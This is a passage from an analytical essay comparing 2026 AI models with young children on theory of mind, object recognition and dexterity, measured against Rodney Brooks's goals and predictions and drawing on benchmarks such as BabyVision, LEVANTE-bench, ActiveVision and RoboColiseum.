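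Every model completely failed one kind of task. In one example, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school. While he is away, Lin moves it to a suitcase and goes out. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look for the flower on the chest. But the flower had been on top of the chest, not inside it, so Adu would see that it was gone as soon as he came back, and presumably also see where it was now.

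De Haan and colleagues think the models fail here because the difference is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene. This seems plausible, and suggests the weakness has more to do with objects and lines of sight than with beliefs. The item is slightly unfair, since a person walking in might well glance at the chest first, and it would be useful to know how eight-year-olds answer it. Even so, Claude's reasoning shows a strong model can recognise a familiar puzzle and miss the detail that makes it a different one.

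### From answers to actions

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that the leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests but can do worse when the format changes slightly. More importantly, it notes that a model may correctly say what someone believes and then fail to act accordingly. Brooks's goal for eight-year-olds covers both understanding what others believe and acting on that understanding.

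The best recent evidence on whether models can act on an understanding of other people favours the models. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had LLMs and 251 people, mostly in their twenties, play games in which they had to anticipate an opponent. In one game, the player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds. The employer, an algorithm, chose whether to inspect and adapted to what the player seemed to expect of it. GPT-5 earned about as much as the people did. GPT-4.1 earned much less, but it caught up when the researchers told it to predict the employer's move before choosing its own. DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed behind even with this instruction. In a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, GPT-5 adjusted to each opponent and did better than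 the people.

This is strong evidence that an LLM can use a guess about someone's mind to choose what to do, and the comparison was with adults. But the games had fixed rules and few possible moves, and they rewarded outwitting the other player. An eight-year-old who sees a stranger searching for something has to notice that the stranger needs help, then decide what to do without a list of options.

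Tests of helping are less common. *MindPower* (2025) criticises most earlier theory-of-mind tests for using multiple choice or short answers and leaving out assistance. Its own benchmark has 590 video examples, according to *MindHelper* (2026). In some, a person has a false belief about their surroundings and needs correcting, and in others the model must infer an unstated goal and complete the task. This is close to what Brooks described, although the model only writes down what a robot should do.

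### LEVANTE-bench

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, June 2026) compares models directly with children. It uses data from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 (1,020 in Colombia, 339 in Germany and 188 in Canada), a range that includes eight-year-olds but not four-year-olds. The six tasks were vocabulary, sentence understanding, mathematics, theory of mind, matrix reasoning (finding the missing piece of a visual pattern) and mental rotation (recognising a rotated shape).

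The researchers tested five families of open-weight vision-language models in a wide range of sizes (Gemma 4, InternVL 3.5, Qwen 3.5, SmolVLM 2 and TinyLLaVA) and three commercial models (GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash). Each model answered every item at least ten times, with the answer options in a different order each time.

Larger models were generally more accurate. The models did relatively well on vocabulary, sentence understanding and mathematics, where GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every item right. Even the commercial models struggled with matrix reasoning, and all the models scored close to chance on mental rotation. LLMs also do well on language elsewhere, but these language tasks are narrow. The child or model picks one of four pictures to match a spoken or written word or sentence, so a system could score perfectly without being able to hold a conversation.

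In the theory-of-mind task, children and models answered questions about the beliefs and feelings of people in stories. Larger models made mistakes like those of more able children, and the smallest models made mistakes like those of less able children, who were often younger. This is some evidence that models and children tend to give the same wrong answers. But children found some questions harder than others, depending on whether they concerned the facts of the story, someone's emotions or a false belief, while the models did about equally well on all three. The models may therefore get their answers in a different way. That would not count against them by Brooks's standard, but it makes it riskier to assume that a model with a child's score has the child's other social abilities.

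The theory-of-mind task has only a few dozen items, and because they are public, some models may have seen them in training. Scores also depend on how the instructions are worded. In preliminary tests, one small model's theory-of-mind score ranged from 40.5% to 59.5% across prompts. The multiple-choice format also removes part of the social task, because the model doesn't have to decide which question about the person is worth asking.

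### Brooks on language models since 2023

Brooks predicted in 2018 that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published papers about it. LLMs fit the prediction well, since the key paper appeared in 2017, but he admits he had no idea it would be LLMs.

Brooks's main complaint is that an LLM produces something that sounds like an answer but may not be true. The first time he used ChatGPT, he wanted help moving a compiler to Apple's M1 chips. It gave him detailed instructions for calling library functions that had convincing names but did not exist. By January 2026 he thought specialised coding assistants had made real progress, though in a narrow field. The complaint is fair, and anyone relying on a care robot should worry about it. It does not by itself put LLMs below a four-year-old, since small children also confidently make things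 up.

His forecast for the decade to 2036 follows from this complaint. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (2025), Brooks predicted that LLMs able to explain which data led to which outputs would be key to deployments that are not "annoying/dangerous/stupid". He also expected companies to surround LLMs with mechanisms that keep them "boxed in", and to compete mainly over these. The forecast will be hard to score because he does not say how to recognise a stupid deployment. It is also about reliability, and he says little in it about whether LLMs will understand people.

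Two of his 2018 predictions are closer to the goals. One was for a conversational agent that carries long-term context and does not easily fall into recognisable patterns. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and deployed systems in 2025. In January 2024 he counted half of this as done, because people could now talk to ChatGPT aloud and it did not fall into such patterns. It still had no memory beyond the text of the current conversation. Two years later he wrote "I was too optimistic", and thought that LLMs would need some kind of memory for events and probably continuous updating. The prediction sets a higher standard than his language goal, but ECW would need such a memory because it has to live with one man for a decade or more.

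The other prediction was about a robot with "any real idea" of its own existence, or of the existence of humans in the way a six-year-old understands them. Brooks marked this NIML, "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050, and left it open in his mid-2026 review. He does not seem to have rescored the four goals, and neither that review nor the January scorecard returns to them. But if robots will not understand people as a six-year-old does before 2050, they will presumably not reach the eight-year-old's level by then either. Whether the prediction holds depends almost entirely on what counts as a "real" idea. GPT-5 can already explain what one character thinks another character believes, but Brooks could reply that this is performance without competence. Unlike the four goals, the prediction does not indicate what a robot would have to do to prove him wrong.

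## Can machines see like a two-year-old and use their hands like a six-year-old?

Brooks's other two goals are the object recognition of a two-year-old and the manual dexterity of a six-year-old. AI models improved quickly at children's picture puzzles in 2026, but most of these puzzles don't test the kind of object recognition Brooks described. Progress in dexterity has been slower and is harder to measure.

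### Picture puzzles

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Vision*, collected 388 picture puzzles of 22 types, starting from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. The puzzles need very little reading or general knowledge. They include finding the piece that fits a gap, following a line through a tangle, and counting the blocks in a stack when some are hidden. Sixteen adults got 94.1% right. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7%, while GPT-5.2 got 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 got 14.2%.

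Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the puzzles to 80 children from one school, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Gemini was the only model that consistently beat the three-year-olds, and it trailed the six-year-olds by about 20 points. On a 20-puzzle test, that gap is about four answers, so the comparison with children's ages is only rough.

The models' mistakes were often strange. In one puzzle, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini described each line's route in words but switched to the wrong line at a crossing, sending the cup and the apple core to each other's bins. The best model scored 20.5% on counting blocks, while the adults scored 100%. Chen and colleagues think the models turn the picture into a rough description, losing the exact shapes, and then reason about the description. This would also help explain why every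 model in LEVANTE-bench scored close to chance at mental rotation.

*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap using ten tasks of 50 questions each. Three children aged six and seven averaged 95.3 out of 100, while GPT-5 scored 67.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.5. GPT-5 came closest to the children on visual memory, with 82, and did worst on tracking, with 48. Three children are a very small sample, but the gap is large. Larger versions of the same open model were not reliably better, and Wang and colleagues concluded that size alone would not fix the problem.

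### What code changes

Scores on BabyVision rose sharply within months. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot reported scores of 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for its own Kimi K3 on that model's launch page (Kimi, 2026). These are close to the adults' 94.1%, but Moonshot let the models write and run Python programs while they worked on each puzzle.

Running code makes a big difference. For its earlier model K2.6, Kimi listed scores with and without Python. GPT-5.4 rose from 49.7% to 80.2% when it could run code, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 51.6% to 68.3%, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.8% to 38.4%. Without code, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score of the three, but it barely beat Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

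A program can enlarge part of a picture, separate it into regions by colour and count them, or search a maze for a way through. The model then only needs to see well enough to choose a method and check the result, so the test partly measures programming, which models are very good at. Brooks could hardly object in principle. The important question, in his terms, is whether the method is a competence that carries over to other pictures or only a good performance on this kind of puzzle.

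The evidence so far suggests that it carries over poorly. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduced ActiveVision, a benchmark of tasks in which people have to keep looking back at a picture. A program draws a puzzle with a known answer, such as a tangle of closed loops, and an image generator turns it into something like a photograph, in which the loops become ropes on driftwood. Three people solved 96.1% of the 85 puzzles, taking about half a minute on each. Without code, GPT-5.5 did best of the models with 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. GPT-5.5's highest reasoning setting cost nearly a hundred times as much per puzzle as its lowest but raised its score by only eight points. In three of the tasks, the models had to follow a path and list what it passed in order, and none got a whole path right.

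With code, Fable 5 scored 50.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 37.6%. The same models had scored 90.5% and 83.6% on BabyVision with Python, although people find the two tests about equally easy. Public puzzles like BabyVision's may have been in the training data, which would explain some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues found two recurring reasons why code failed on their own puzzles: standard image-processing code is unreliable on realistic images, and the models see too poorly to notice its mistakes. In one hedge maze, Claude's program treated a shaded hedge as a path, and Claude accepted the route even though a glance at the picture would have shown that it was wrong.

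The shadowed hedge involves something close to colour constancy, which is one of Brooks's requirements for a two-year-old's vision. A program that sorts pixels by brightness lacks it unless someone builds it in. The models were also too slow. They took 12 to 15 minutes per puzzle with code, and ECW could not spend that long deciding whether an object on the floor is a sock.

Zhang and colleagues tested models from the middle of 2026, and newer ones may do better. But the newest models still get many questions about images wrong, even when they can run code. *VIALS-AA* (2026), published in November by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, reports results on 161 questions about scientific images. The models could run code and inspect the images any number of times. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, 64%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol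 and got about the same score, so using tools more did not guarantee better answers. These questions are very different from anything a toddler does, and some of the errors may be mistakes about the science rather than about what the images show.

### Chairs, rocks and giraffes

A machine could fail all of these tests and still meet Brooks's goal. Few two-year-olds could count hidden blocks or follow a rope through a dozen crossings, and even the three-year-olds did worse than Gemini on BabyVision. A machine could also pass the tests without being able to do what Brooks asked for.

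The easiest part of Brooks's goal is naming a new example of a familiar kind of object, as the small girl did with his key. Vision-language models can clearly do this and, unlike the image-labelling systems he criticised, can also answer questions about an image.

The evidence is less clear for the chair with the wrong number of legs. KidVis includes pictures of abnormal bodies, such as a cat with five legs, and Wang and colleagues report that models often gave the normal number of body parts instead of the number in the picture. The models had evidently recognised the cat, which is what Brooks cares about, but they seem to have answered from their general knowledge of cats. A model like this would probably still recognise a chair with a missing leg as a chair, but it might not notice that the chair will tip over.

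That matters for the next part of the goal, because a child deciding whether a rock would do as a seat has to see what that particular rock allows. The closest evidence comes from RoboColiseum, a set of simulated robot tasks described in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an October 2026 report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. In one task, a model had to lift a pot with two robot arms. It recognised the pot but failed because it gripped it awkwardly. When the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily. Any current language model can explain what a pot's handles are for, so the model probably had this information but did not use it when it had to act, whereas a two-year-old looking for a seat needs no such hint. This is only one example, and a better test would show models photographs of rocks, logs and low walls and compare their choices with where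 people actually sit.

One-shot learning, for which Brooks's example is a giraffe, has the least evidence. BabyVision, KidVis and ActiveVision do not teach a model a new kind of thing and then test whether it recognises other examples of it. In the closest task, from ActiveVision, the model sees a newly invented outline and has to count its exact copies in a larger picture. Without using code, no model solved more than one of the five puzzles, while people solved all five. The task is easier than Brooks's because the copies are identical, whereas a stuffed giraffe looks quite unlike a live one, but it is harder because missing a single copy makes the answer wrong.

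A fair test of a model that has seen thousands of giraffes in training would need an invented animal or tool. The model would see it once, perhaps as a drawing, and then have to recognize the same kind of thing in photographs and as a toy. Testers should also check that two-year-olds can do this.

### Why hands are hard

When a child picks up a ripe strawberry, her eyes guide her hand until she touches it. Her fingers then cover much of the fruit, so she relies on touch to tell whether it is slipping or she is squeezing too hard. A camera gives a robot little help at this point, because a gentle grip and a crushing one can look the same. Sleeves and shoelaces are harder still because they change shape whenever the robot moves them, so a plan based on the first picture soon goes out of date. A robot that has learned these skills in one kitchen must also handle different drawers and cloths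 in the next.

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, posted on 26 September 2025, Brooks predicted that the humanoid robots then being trained would not become dexterous, even though technology companies and investors were spending hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps billions, on the training (Edwards, 2025, *Pioneering roboticist Rodney Brooks says humanoid robots matching human skills*). Touch is central to his argument. Tesla and the robotics company Figure were training their robots on videos of people doing tasks, and a video does not record what the person's hands feel. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch alone, most densely packed near the fingertips. AI learned to recognise speech and images from large collections of recordings, but there is no comparable tradition of recording touch. Brooks suspected that companies would make faster progress if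 they spent a fifth as much and gave it all to university researchers.

Brooks also criticized the business plans, calling Elon Musk's vision of humanoid assistants "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*).

Brooks is probably right that video leaves out something important, but this is a reason to expect delay rather than failure, because robots may still be able to learn dexterity from different data. Companies could record touch with sensors on people's gloves or on the robots' own fingers. That would take years, since nobody knows yet which measurements matter most.

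### The case for more data

People who expect large data sets to make robots dexterous can point to the sudden advance in object recognition around 2012. They can also question how much touch a robot needs. Surgeons have long stitched wounds with remote-controlled robots that gave them little or no sense of touch, so sight can evidently replace much of it. Brooks could answer that the surgeons had handled things all their lives and could guess from the picture what they would have felt.

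Some results with real robots support the optimists. In 2024 Google DeepMind showed a two-armed robot tying shoelaces, one of Brooks's own examples, after people had steered robots through that particular task thousands of times. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a wheeled robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It often made mistakes, and putting things away is much easier than tying a lace. Brooks's six-year-old combines dexterity with the ability to cope with new places, and she learns to tie her shoes from far fewer attempts.

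A newer approach is to let a general-purpose language model control the robot. RoboColiseum compared models built for robot control with four of the strongest general-purpose models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. The general-purpose models were better at following instructions and understanding space, and Claude scored highest among them, with 76.3% overall. But all four were worse than Paimon, a specialised model, at manipulation tasks such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves.

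This kind of control can be slow. In one set of trials from the same tests, 华尔街见闻 reports, the full system succeeded 90% of the time and took about 32 minutes on average. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, success fell to 80% and the time rose to 58 minutes. In another trial, the model had to put blocks into a box in four different arrangements. It managed all four with a record of what it had already tried, but only two without it. In both failures, it picked up the block and then repeated the same unsuccessful movement. A six-year-old gets this kind of feedback from her own hands and remembers what she has just done.

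Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to meeting Brooks's demand for unfamiliar places. Language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times, then has to do it in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting, keeping only the notes and code it has written. This is a good test of whether a skill carries over, and five attempts is very little practice. However, a simulated cloth or sponge behaves only roughly like a real one, so success there would be better evidence of planning than of touch. Simulation is also the obvious way to give robots the inexpensive practice they have lacked. If skills learned there work on real robots, robot hands could improve much faster than Brooks expects.

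### Brooks's dates

Even a dexterous humanoid might be useless as an ECW. Brooks thinks people cannot yet safely stand near a two-legged robot while it walks, and that heavier robots are more dangerous. In his January 2026 scorecard, which New Savanna (2026) quotes at length, he says many manufacturers are now introducing light robots, apparently for this reason. But light robots cannot carry much and "certainly can’t provide physical support to elderly humans", which human carers do all the time. He points out that care at home is one of the main arguments for building robots in human shape. Better training data would not remove this objection, but a heavy robot on wheels might. Brooks expects plenty of robots called humanoids in fifteen years' time, but he thinks they will look like neither people nor today's humanoids.

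Brooks's 2018 predictions were less pessimistic than his recent essays sound. He expected dexterous robot hands to become generally available between 2030 and 2040. For a robot that can find its way around almost any American home, despite steps and clutter, he expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. He expected a robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks no earlier than 2028. In his mid-2026 review he found no solid demonstration of such help, which is consistent with that date but cannot yet confirm it. He has also added a stricter forecast that robots in actual use will remain far less dexterous than human hands throughout the decade to 2036.

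These dates are hard to reconcile. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a really solid laboratory demonstration, and longer to become a product. If robots need new ideas about touch, as he argues, and researchers began working seriously on them in 2025, the demonstrations would arrive between 2035 and 2045. For such hands to be on general sale by 2040, the research would have to go unusually well, or the companies he criticises would have to be partly right about data.
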